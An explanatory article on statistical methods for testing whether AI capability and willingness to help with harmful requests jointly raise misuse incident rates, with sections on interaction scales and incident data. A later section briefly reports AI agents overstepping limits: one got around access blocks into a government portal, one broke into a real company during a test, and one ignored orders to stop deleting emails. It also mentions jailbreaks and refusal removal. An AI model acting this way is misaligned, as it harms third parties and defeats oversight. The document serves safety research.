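# Testing whether AI capability and misuse propensity jointly raise incident rates: continuous interaction models for deployment data

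## The question, and why the two traits might reinforce each other

People misuse AI systems to write malware, run scams or look for help with weapons. How often this happens with a given system plausibly depends on two traits, how much it can do and how readily it goes along with harmful requests. A system that could take a novice through a network intrusion from start to finish but refuses nearly every request to do so should cause few incidents. So should a system that agrees to anything but produces code that doesn't run. A system as capable as the first and as willing as the second might cause a great many. The question is whether it would cause more than the two traits would separately add.

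Suppose a weak, unwilling system is involved in 1 misuse incident per million sessions, a capable but unwilling one in 3, and a weak but willing one in 4. Capability alone adds 2 incidents and willingness alone adds 3, so if the two effects simply add up, a system with both traits should be involved in 6 incidents per million sessions. If it is involved in 15, the traits reinforce each other, and "synergy" here means the excess of 9.

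Some AI systems have both traits to some degree. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then among its strongest models, in some tests where the model operates a computer. These tests don't show whether the combination leads to more incidents in real-world use.

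### The terms

*Capability* is how well an AI system can carry out a task when it tries, either overall or in a field such as cybersecurity. "When it tries" matters because a refusal can look like a failure. In hacking challenges run for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one of the models tested sometimes offered general strategy without taking the steps itself, which may have contributed to its score of zero on the hard challenges. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biosecurity, avoids this problem by excluding refused runs from the pass rate.

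*Misuse propensity* is how readily an AI system complies with harmful requests, apart from how well it then performs. It is easy to confuse with a general lack of caution. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models given identical biology prompts refused anywhere from 0.6% to 94.9% of them, but some of the prompts were harmless, so the range reflects overcaution as well as refusal of harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured the two separately in 21 models and found practically no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Misuse propensity can also be confused with capability, because a model can score low for harmful output either by refusing or by performing poorly. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, traced one small model's low scores mainly to refusal, though a reader might have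 assumed the model lacked the ability.

A *misuse incident* is a recorded event in which a person used a deployed AI system to cause or attempt harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts an incident as misuse even if the system worked as designed. A warning about possible harm is not an incident. When OpenAI cautioned in December 2025 that its coming models might pose a high cybersecurity risk, the OECD's incident monitor filed the story as a hazard because nobody had yet reported any harm (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025).

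Ordinary failures don't qualify either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates hazards in which a model succeeds at something we do not want from hazards in which it fails at something we want. Both are common. In *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents drawn from news, the biggest category is lack of capability or robustness, at 19.78%, followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at 18.16%. Failures due to lack of capability or robustness should become rarer as systems improve. If an analyst pooled them with misuse, greater capability would reduce the failures while increasing the misuse, and the analyst could easily conclude that capability had no effect.

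*Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as sessions or user-months, and the *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. Thirty incidents in 10 million sessions is a rate of 3 per million, while thirty in 100 million sessions is a rate of 0.3 per million. Raw incident counts would nearly always make the most heavily used system look the most dangerous.

Both traits vary by degree. A *continuous score* can take any value along a scale, so it distinguishes a system scoring 62 from one scoring 68, whereas a label such as "high" would group them together.

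To relate such scores to the incident rate, an analyst fits a regression, a method for estimating how an outcome goes with several variables at once. A *regression coefficient* is the amount by which the outcome changes, on average, when one variable rises by a unit and the others stay put. That definition assumes the effect of each trait is the same whatever the level of the other, which is exactly the point in dispute. So the analyst adds a *product term*: the capability score multiplied by the misuse propensity score, entered as one more variable with its own coefficient. If both scores run from 0 to 10, the invented rates above fit this equation:

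incidents per million sessions = 1 + 0.2 × capability + 0.3 × propensity + 0.09 × capability × propensity

Without the interaction term, each additional point of misuse propensity adds 0.3 incidents per million sessions in every system. With it, the increase depends on the system's capability and is 0.3 at capability 0, 0.75 at capability 5 and 1.2 at capability 10.

### From an attempt to a recorded incident

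The product term should matter because misuse has to pass through several steps to become a recorded incident: someone attempts it, the system complies, the help is good enough to be useful, harm follows, and somebody notices and records it. Misuse propensity affects whether the system complies, and capability affects the quality of its help. A failure at either step usually prevents an incident, so extra capability makes no difference to a request the system refuses, nor does extra willingness to a task it can't do. This is a fairly strong reason to expect an interaction, since the traits multiply if the steps behave like successive filters.

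The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes a related point in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information the model gives may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

Whether a model is "good enough" also depends on the user's skill. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the path to causing harm as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, AI supplies some of the missing ones, and the rest still separate the actor from harm. A skilled intruder may need only one rung, which a mediocre model can provide, while a beginner needs most of the ladder. Capability should therefore matter most when the people attempting harm are unskilled. Past some level, more capability may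 add little because the model already gives users enough help for what they want to do.

Both traits can also affect the other steps. For example, attackers can choose which AI system to use. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes a hacker who used a DeepSeek model to scan and break into systems while Western AI platforms refused offensive tasks. If refusals sent him to DeepSeek, they moved the incident from one system's record to another's. Compliance would then raise a system's incident rate both by letting requests through and by attracting more of them. Capability could also attract attempts.

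Incident counts also depend on what gets recorded. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public log of reported attacks, warns that its counts show "what got noticed and written up". If developers watch their strongest models most closely, those models will have fuller records of misuse even if people misuse them no more than other models. And because the definition of a misuse incident includes attempts, some records will describe failed ones. The larger the share of failed attempts, the less recorded incidents will depend on capability, and the weaker any synergy will look.

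Whether a system complies also depends on how determined the attacker is. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it tested. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the other. A system that refuses plain requests may still comply with a persistent attacker, so a misuse propensity score based on plain requests is a better guide to how the system responds to casual misusers than to persistent ones.

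### What depends on the answer

Under synergy, a given rise in compliance causes more incidents in a stronger model. With the invented figures, raising misuse propensity by one point adds four times as many incidents per session at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. A refusal standard that is tolerable for a weak model would therefore be lax for a strong one, and safeguards should tighten as capability grows. If a developer improved a model's skills without changing its refusal behaviour, that behaviour would still lead to more incidents.

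Under synergy, a given rise in capability also increases incident rates more in a more compliant system. This matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The UK institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from these models. For a user willing to do that, misuse propensity is close to its maximum whatever the developer intended, so under synergy each gain in capability has its largest effect on incident rates.

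Without synergy, the two traits can be managed separately. A regulator could set one limit on capability and another on compliance, and different teams could enforce them without consulting each other, because a one-point increase in compliance would add the same number of incidents per session in any system, however capable. Heavily used systems would still deserve more attention, since the same incident rate over more sessions yields more incidents.

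Some current practice already leans towards the first picture. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes real-time cyber safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models, and the UK institute argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which dangerous uses become easy and common. But defences don't automatically get stronger as models become more capable. The institute found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

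The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of general-purpose AI models, defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such risk "alone or in combination" with others. It lists capabilities and propensities separately, and its other sources include the number of users and the potential number of malicious actors. These cover most of the variables an incident model needs, but the code does not specify how they combine.

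### Has anyone tested it?

Researchers commonly argue that capability and propensity should be considered together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that judging how likely dangerous capabilities are to cause harm requires assessing a system's propensities to use them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves" and calls for models that connect capabilities and deployment context to actual harms.

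The most direct statement comes from work on measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction, as background, that a sufficient level of capabilities and certain propensities are together "risk catalysers". The researchers pushed six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and a tendency to make claims about things the model does not know, and then predicted how the models would do on tasks. Capabilities and propensities together gave better predictions than either alone. This isn't evidence of synergy, because two effects that simply add up would also predict better than one, and none of the four tendencies is willingness to help with harm. The "risk catalysers" claim is therefore a hypothesis when applied to misuse incidents.

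Evidence from real incidents is limited and mixed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reports in the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", with many cases involving single-purpose systems. This is a good reason not to treat capability as a proxy for danger. But the review covers all kinds of harm, including failures as well as misuse, and a weak overall correlation is compatible with the two traits reinforcing each other. If most capable systems refuse most harmful requests, capability will have little effect on average, even if it matters a great deal in the few systems that comply. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that experts blame stronger models for the increase in attacks. Growing use may also explain some of the increase,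 but we can't tell how much without data on how much the models are used.

Anthropic's own records are closer to what a test would need. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. All the accounts come from one developer, so the data can't be used to compare its systems with other developers' more or less compliant ones. The data also don't give a rate of misuse per session, because they cover only banned accounts.

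Searches up to late 2026 found no published study that uses incident data to test whether capability and misuse propensity jointly raise incident rates. The nearest is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates a model's expected harm from its capability and release conditions, and calibrates the cyber part with public incident data. Calibration sets the parameter values in a risk model whose structure the analyst has already chosen, whereas a test for synergy has to allow the coefficient on the product of capability and propensity to be zero.

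The gap is not very surprising. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also describes a practical obstacle. Public databases mostly hold high-level information, and although developers can collect detailed records about their own systems, outsiders cannot analyse records that stay inside the company.

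## Decide what counts as synergy

So far synergy has meant that the two traits together raise the incident rate by more than the sum of their separate increases. An analyst could also ask whether the joint rate exceeds what multiplying their separate effects would predict, and the two questions can have different answers on the same data.

In an invented example, a baseline system has 2 misuse incidents per 10 million sessions. A system with one more unit of capability has 4, a system with one more unit of misuse propensity has 6, and a system with one more unit of both has 12. Capability alone adds 2 incidents and propensity alone adds 4, so adding the effects predicts a joint rate of 8, which is 4 below the actual rate. But capability alone also doubles the rate and propensity alone triples it, so multiplying the effects predicts a joint rate of 12, which leaves no surplus.

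If the joint rate is 9 instead, the traits reinforce each other by the additive standard, because 9 is 1 more than the sum, but they dampen each other by the multiplicative standard, because 9 is 3 less than the product.

### The measures

Write r₀₀ for the baseline rate, r₁₀ for the rate with more capability only, r₀₁ for the rate with more propensity only, and r₁₁ for the rate with both. *Additive synergy* means that this contrast is above zero:

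additive contrast = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀

The baseline comes back in at the end because subtracting both r₁₀ and r₀₁ removes it twice. *Multiplicative interaction* means that this ratio differs from 1:

multiplicative ratio = (r₁₁ × r₀₀) ÷ (r₁₀ × r₀₁)

Some studies publish only rate ratios (RR), which are the rates divided by the baseline rate. These are enough to detect additive synergy, using the *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI:

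RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

RERI equals the additive contrast divided by the baseline rate, so the two always have the same sign. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman also proposed a *synergy index*, which divides the joint excess over baseline by the sum of the separate excesses:

S = (RR₁₁ − 1) ÷ [(RR₁₀ − 1) + (RR₀₁ − 1)]

An index above 1 means additive synergy. With the invented rates of 2, 4 and 6, the measures for four possible joint rates are as follows.

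| Joint rate | Additive contrast | RERI | Synergy index | Multiplicative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.17 | 1.25 |

Between 8 and 12, the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale, a pattern that also occurs in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer risks of 1.1 per 1,000 for people with neither exposure, 6.7 for asbestos alone, 9.5 for smoking alone and 45 for both. The additive contrast is about 30 extra cases per 1,000, while the multiplicative ratio is 0.78.

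They also point out that if two factors both affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. A reader who is told that capability and propensity "interact", but not on which scale, therefore learns only that both affect the incident rate.

RERI shows the direction of additive synergy but is a poor guide to its size, because it is measured relative to the baseline incident rate. An RERI of 2 means 4 extra incidents per 10 million sessions if the baseline is 2 per 10 million, but 0.02 extra incidents if the baseline is 0.01. RERI can also mislead if a higher score means less risk, as it would if an analyst used a refusal score in place of a propensity score. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) gives the example of two drugs that each cut a risk by 75%. An RERI of zero would require a relative risk of −0.5 for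 people taking both, which is impossible. Recoding the scores so that higher always means riskier avoids this problem.

### Steps and starting points

Capability and propensity are continuous scores, so there is no natural "with" and "without". Analysts usually model the logarithm of the rate, with C for capability and P for propensity:

log(rate) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃CP

On this scale b₃ measures multiplicative interaction, and e raised to the power b₃ is the multiplicative ratio for one-unit steps. Knol, van der Tweel and colleagues, in *Estimating interaction on an additive scale between continuous determinants* (2007), showed how to recover additive interaction from the same coefficients. They worked with a logistic model, whose odds ratios are close to rate ratios when the outcome is rare:

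RERI = exp(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − exp(b₁) − exp(b₂) + 1

This describes a one-unit step in each score starting from zero. Zero can be an odd place to start. Their own example used age and body mass index (BMI) as predictors of high blood pressure, and no adult has an age or a BMI of zero. VanderWeele and Knol give a general version for a move from c₀ to c₁ in capability and from p₀ to p₁ in propensity. The three rate ratios that go into RERI are then:

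RR₁₀ = exp[(c₁ − c₀)(b₁ + b₃p₀)]

RR₀₁ = exp[(p₁ − p₀)(b₂ + b₃c₀)]

RR₁₁ = exp[(c₁ − c₀)b₁ + (p₁ − p₀)b₂ + (c₁p₁ − c₀p₀)b₃]

Step size affects RERI because exponentials curve upwards. Suppose each unit of capability doubles the rate, each unit of propensity triples it, and b₃ is zero. One-unit steps give an RERI of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Two-unit steps give 36 − 4 − 9 + 1 = 24, twelve times as much. In the blood pressure data, which covered 4,897 adults in Utrecht, RERI was 0.011 for steps of one year and one BMI unit, and 1.031 for steps of ten years and five BMI units.

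The starting point can even change the sign of RERI. With the same doubling and tripling but a multiplicative ratio of 0.75 per unit, as in the case where the joint rate is 9, RERI is 0.5 when both scores start at zero. When both start at one, another unit of capability multiplies the rate by only 1.5, another unit of propensity by 2.25, and both together by about 2.53, so RERI is 2.53 − 1.5 − 2.25 + 1, or about −0.22. One fitted model can therefore imply additive synergy among systems with low capability and propensity scores and the reverse among systems with higher scores. An RERI for continuous scores means little unless the analyst states where each step begins and ends, and both ends should be scores that real systems have.

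### What the steps of misuse predict

The path from an attempt to an incident suggests what to expect on each scale. In its simplest form it is a product:

rate = attempts × P(comply) × P(success given compliance)

P stands for probability, and success means the system's help leads to a recorded incident. Suppose people make 100 attempts per 10 million sessions, the baseline system complies with 10% of them, and 20% of the compliant answers lead to an incident, which gives the baseline rate of 2 incidents. One more unit of capability alone raises the chance of success to 40%, which gives 4 incidents. One more unit of propensity alone raises compliance to 30%, which gives 6. Both changes together give 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 incidents per 10 million sessions.

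Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(rate) = log(attempts) + log P(comply) + log P(success given compliance)

If propensity affects only the second term and capability only the third, no term depends on both, so the product term in a log-rate model is zero. The additive contrast is still large. It equals attempts × the gain in compliance × the gain in success, here 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. An analyst who looked only at the product term would report no interaction, although a third of the 12 incidents are beyond what the two separate effects add up to.

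Epidemiologists know this pattern from diseases that develop in stages. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease with two independent stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the first chance to 2% and another raises the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The multiplicative ratio is exactly 1 and the additive contrast is positive. For the same reason, *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, which concerns early risk factors for conditions such as autism, treats the multiplicative model as the right one when factors act at successive stages. But *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular mechanism. A ratio of 1 in incident data would therefore be consistent with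 capability and propensity acting at successive stages, but it wouldn't prove that they do.

Saturation is one of several departures from the simple chain that would move the product term away from zero. If capability merely stops helping beyond some level, its own curve flattens, and a straight-line model can then show an interaction where there is none. A true negative product term needs a ceiling that the two traits reach together, which persistent attackers could create. With the invented figures, a single attempt leads to an incident with probability 2%, 4%, 6% or 12%, depending on the system. If each attacker tries up to ten times and stops at the first success, the chance that an attacker causes an incident rises to 18.3%, 33.5%, 46.1% or 72.1%. The multiplicative ratio falls to 0.85, but the additive contrast is still positive, at about 11 percentage points. If attackers try up to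 fifty times, most of them succeed even with a system that has only one of the two traits, and the additive contrast also turns negative, at about −19 points.

A capability threshold can push the interaction term the other way. Suppose a system below the threshold is too weak for its compliance to cause incidents, but 2 incidents per 10 million sessions are recorded regardless of the system, perhaps because investigators wrongly blame the AI. The rate below the threshold is then 2 at both low and high propensity. If the rate above the threshold is 4 with low propensity and 8 with high, the additive contrast is 4 and the multiplicative ratio is 2, so there is synergy on both scales. Without those 2 recorded incidents, the rate below the threshold would be zero, which a model of log rates can't represent.

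Mistaken incident records can create a product term even without a threshold. Adding 1 mistaken incident to each of the rates 2, 4, 6 and 12 leaves the additive contrast at 4 but raises the multiplicative ratio from 1 to 1.11. A small positive product term may therefore reflect mistaken records.

Attackers could also produce a positive interaction term if they seek out systems that score high on both capability and misuse propensity, because attempts would then rise fastest where both scores are high. If that raised attempts by half for the system with both traits, its rate would be 18 instead of 12, and the ratio would be 1.5.

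### The case for each scale

The additive scale measures differences in the number of incidents, which is what most policy questions need. Suppose a developer can apply a safeguard to only one of two systems, and it lowers misuse propensity by one unit over 10 million sessions. It would cut incidents from 6 to 2 on the less capable system, preventing 4, and from 12 to 4 on the more capable one, preventing 8. If the joint rate is 9 instead of 12, the safeguard still prevents more incidents on the more capable system, 5 compared with 4. But comparing ratios would favour the less capable system, because the safeguard divides its rate by 3 and the more capable system's rate by only 2.25. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients.

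Their medical examples show how the lack of a multiplicative interaction can mislead. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of venous thrombosis by about the same factor whether or not a woman carries the factor V Leiden mutation. But carriers start from a risk about seven times higher, so the same factor adds far more cases per thousand carriers than per thousand non-carriers. The mutation is therefore relevant to the decision to take oral contraceptives.

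Counting cases also shows how far causes overlap. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 35 lung cancers among 1,000 smokers exposed to asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of them, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. The two numbers sum to more than 35 because 21 of the cancers needed both causes, so removing either one would prevent them. Similarly, a developer could prevent an incident that needs both capability and misuse propensity by lowering either one.

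Additive measures can sometimes establish that such cases exist. A positive additive contrast implies that some incidents happen only when both traits are higher, provided that neither trait ever prevents an incident and the analyst has dealt with other causes that could distort the comparison. The first assumption is doubtful here, since a more capable model might recognize a disguised request that a weaker one would miss. VanderWeele and Knol show that without this assumption, RERI must exceed 1 to support the same conclusion. The joint rate of 12, with an RERI of 2, passes this stricter test, but the joint rate of 9 does not.

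The multiplicative scale has practical advantages. A log-rate model can't predict a negative number of incidents, whereas a model that adds effects can. Incomplete records also distort ratios less. If investigators record one in five incidents for every system, the additive contrast shrinks to a fifth of its true size, while the multiplicative ratio and RERI stay the same. Some evidence suggests that ratios vary less than differences across medical studies, though VanderWeele and Knol suspect that this may partly reflect differences in statistical power.

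The multiplicative scale also suits questions about mechanism. If compliance and success are separate filters, the expected ratio is 1. A clear departure from 1 suggests that another process is involved, such as attackers choosing which systems to use or a ceiling on harm.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised a more general objection to interactions that depend on a scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which correct answers decline faster over time in one condition than in another. This does not establish that forgetting is faster in that condition, because the researcher wants to measure the quality of the stored memory but observes only the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. The interaction remained under two of them, disappeared under one, and reversed under the last. Only crossover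 interactions remain under every rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Here, a crossover interaction would mean that more capability lowered the incident rate in unwilling systems and raised it in willing ones.

The invented rates don't cross over, so taking logarithms removes the synergy at a joint rate of 12 and reverses it at 9. This dependence on scale is a serious problem for anyone who treats incidents as a sign of some hidden "dangerousness", but much less so for a regulator who wants fewer incidents, because the number of incidents is then the quantity of interest. A test of whether capability and misuse propensity jointly raise incident rates should therefore put the additive scale first and use the multiplicative scale to help explain why.

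Katsoulis and colleagues show that if each trait raises the rate on its own, a joint effect that equals or exceeds the product must also exceed the sum. A zero or positive product term in a log-rate model then implies additive synergy as well. If the term is negative, there may or may not be additive synergy.

### Interaction and effect modification

A product term can also represent two causal claims, which VanderWeele (2009) separates in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*. *Interaction* in his strict sense involves two interventions, so here it concerns what would happen to the incident rate if someone changed both capability and propensity. *Effect modification* involves one intervention whose effect differs between groups. For example, reducing propensity might prevent more incidents in highly capable systems than in weak ones.

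VanderWeele's example is a blood pressure drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour, because hair colour is correlated with a gene that affects the response. Hair colour modifies the drug's effect, so it could help doctors choose whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works.

Capability could predict how often compliance leads to incidents without affecting it. Suppose compliance leads to incidents mainly in systems that can run code and use other software, and developers give those tools mostly to their most capable models. We could then use capability scores to find the systems where better refusals would prevent the most incidents, but limiting capability without removing the tools might prevent none.

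A real interaction can also fail to show up in a comparison of existing systems because something else cancels it. For example, if developers monitor their strongest models more closely and quickly ban people who misuse them, compliance may appear no more harmful in strong systems than in weak ones, even though greater capability would make it more harmful under equal monitoring.

The two claims require different adjustments. To learn where lower propensity helps most, an analyst has to adjust for confounders of propensity, meaning other factors that affect both propensity and the incident rate. Public weights are probably one, since users can strip refusals from open models and developers can't easily ban anyone from using them. To learn what would happen if both traits changed, the analyst also has to adjust for confounders of capability, such as access to tools in the example above. Adjusting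 for both sets of confounders is much harder with records of real incidents.

### Name the scale first and report both

The analyst should choose the main scale before seeing the data. If both traits affect the rate, they interact on some scale, so an analyst who chooses afterwards can nearly always find an interaction. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, note that neither the data nor model fit can identify the right scale, so the choice has to come from the purpose of the study. The written plan should also fix the start and end of each step in capability and propensity, because the sign of RERI can depend on them, and say whether the claim is about interaction or effect modification.

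The results should then cover both scales. Standard software prints the product term but leaves additive measures to the user. VanderWeele and Knol report that only one of 75 studies sampled from leading epidemiology journals gave an additive measure. Their earlier paper, *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012), recommends reporting the separate and joint effects against a single baseline, both interaction measures with confidence intervals, and a list of the confounders adjusted for. For the invented joint rate of 9, a fair summary would be that the two traits together cause 1 more incident per 10 million sessions than the sum of their separate effects, and 25% fewer incidents than their separate multipliers would predict.

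## Turn incident records into rates

Every measure of synergy compares incident rates, so the analyst needs a count of misuse incidents and a measure of usage for each system. Public records include some of the incidents but very little usage data.

### One row per model version, harm domain and period

The most useful dataset has one row for each model version, in each harm domain, in each period. An invented one might begin like this:

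| Model version | Harm domain | Quarter | Misuse incidents | Sessions (millions) | Incidents per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.0 | Cybercrime | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1.5 |
| A 1.0 | Fraud | 1 | 9 | 20 | 4.5 |
| A 1.1 | Cybercrime | 2 | 1 | 25 | 0.4 |
| B 2.0 | Cybercrime | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Versions need separate rows because a developer can change how a model behaves without changing the product's name. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. These conversations aren't misuse, but the drop shows how much change a single row for "ChatGPT, 2025" could hide.

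Each domain needs its own row because a model may be good at hacking and poor at biology, and may refuse one kind of request more often than the other. Both rows for A 1.0 have the same 20 million sessions because developers rarely publish how much use falls in each domain. The fraud rate may therefore be higher only because more people attempt fraud, so comparing different models within one domain is safer than comparing one model's rates across domains.

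Rows for models with no incidents matter as much as the others, but an incident database leaves them out. Suppose ten models have identical scores and a million sessions each. One has 3 incidents and the other nine have none. The rate for models of this kind is 0.3 per million sessions, but an analyst who saw only the model with incidents would estimate 3 per million. The error is worst where incidents are rarest, probably among systems with low capability and low misuse propensity, which are the baseline for comparing all the others.

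Incident counts of zero will be common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded self-driving car incidents in 57% of the months studied, even across a whole industry. The analyst should therefore start from a list of deployed model versions and attach incidents to it, so that versions without incidents are included.

A count of zero also means little without the number of sessions. If model B 2.0 had the same true incident rate as A 1.0, we would expect 0.6 incidents in its 4 million sessions. If incidents occur independently, the chance of seeing none would be 55%.

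### Where the records come from

Five collections cover much of the public evidence. Volunteers submit press articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them into incidents. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses language models to pick out AI-related events from a news feed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also uses language models, but to reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports. The public log *AI Hacking Incidents* and Guru and colleagues' study of banned Anthropic accounts cover only cyberattacks.

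| Source | Who reports | Size | What it codes | Is the model named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly from press articles | Incident numbers up to 1846 by late 2026 | Implicated systems, developers, deployers | Sometimes |
| OECD | News outlets | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 | Harm type, industry, AI task, autonomy | Only in the text, if at all |
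| MIT | Same as the AI Incident Database | Same incidents | Intent, human or AI cause, timing, risk domain | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | AI developers, security firms, governments, press | 289 attacks, to 17 November 2026 | Strength of evidence, how much the AI did itself | In 119 of 289 |
| Guru and colleagues | One developer | 832 accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Attack techniques, interface, risk score | Always Claude |

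The collections' sizes mostly reflect how each one is compiled. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two general databases earlier in 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, although both probably draw on much the same news. The OECD monitor also had 5,312 hazards, over a third of its entries, and any count of misuse incidents has to exclude them.

Growth in a database can also reflect its editors' interests. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026. They include a cluster from Kosovo, because Atherton came across manipulated election media there and worked backwards through the local press. This is a good way to find neglected incidents, but the resulting cluster is poor evidence that Kosovo has an unusually high incident rate.

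*AI Hacking Incidents* is the best public starting point for the cyber domain because it grades its evidence. It rates 146 of the 289 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. But only 57 are covered by two or more independent publishers. The yearly counts (5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026) also combine any rise in attacks with a rise in reporting.

Anthropic's accounts have the richest detail, but they are a selected sample. Guru and colleagues kept only banned accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify. Up to 35 of the 100 points in their risk score also depend on how well the model could enable the requested harm and on the interface. An analyst who counted only accounts of "medium risk or higher" as incidents would therefore build capability into the outcome and automatically create some association between the two.

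### Separate misuse from accidents and unprompted agents

Misuse propensity should mainly affect incidents in which somebody made a harmful request. The general databases mix these with many other kinds of incident. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database included both a case of misuse, in which a Florida man was accused of using AI to make sexual images of a former neighbour, and an accident, in which a medical transcription tool added false drug use to a patient's record.

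The same page included an incident in which a police officer tracked a woman with a licence-plate reader. That is also misuse, but refusal benchmarks don't cover licence-plate readers, so the incident can't go into a model that requires a propensity score for every system.

Incidents in which agents cause harm unprompted are a third category. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending in June 2026 got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal. The database's *AI agent system developers* page describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose domain matched that of a fictional target. No user had asked for harm to the portal or the company, so a model that refused every harmful request might still have done the same. Such incidents may well become more common as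 capability grows, but they depend on a different propensity from compliance with harmful requests. Pooling them with misuse would inflate the estimated effect of capability and obscure the effect of compliance.

How much the AI does by itself is a poor basis for separating misuse from other incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes 25 attacks that the AI ran on its own and 67 that it ran semi-autonomously, but these are still misuse because attackers started them. Thematic groupings don't help much either. Atherton's group for agents and cybersecurity includes both a ransomware operation driven by a language model and an agent that tried to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop.

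MIT's codes for intent and cause are more useful. Incidents coded as both intentional and caused by humans are the closest match to misuse, and MIT classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. MIT reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for a first sort, but with counts this small, someone should then read every remaining record.

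### Choose the exposure

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that exposure is hard to measure in nearly every area of AI. Self-driving cars are largely an exception because companies record the miles the cars drive. For chatbots and agents, the main candidate measures are sessions, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), users and downloads.

The choice of denominator can decide whether there is additive synergy. The earlier rates of 2, 4, 6 and 12 incidents per 10 million sessions have an additive contrast of 4. Suppose people give the more capable systems longer tasks, so those systems use twice as many tokens per session. Per token, their rates fall by half relative to the others, which gives 2, 2, 6 and 6 and an additive contrast of zero.

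Sessions are usually the better choice for this test. More capable systems can do longer tasks, so dividing by tokens removes some of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure. Users are a rougher measure, because one person may open the system once a month and another may run it all day. Attempts at misuse would be the ideal exposure, but attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues label the trend in AI cyberattacks per unit of exposure "unclassifiable".

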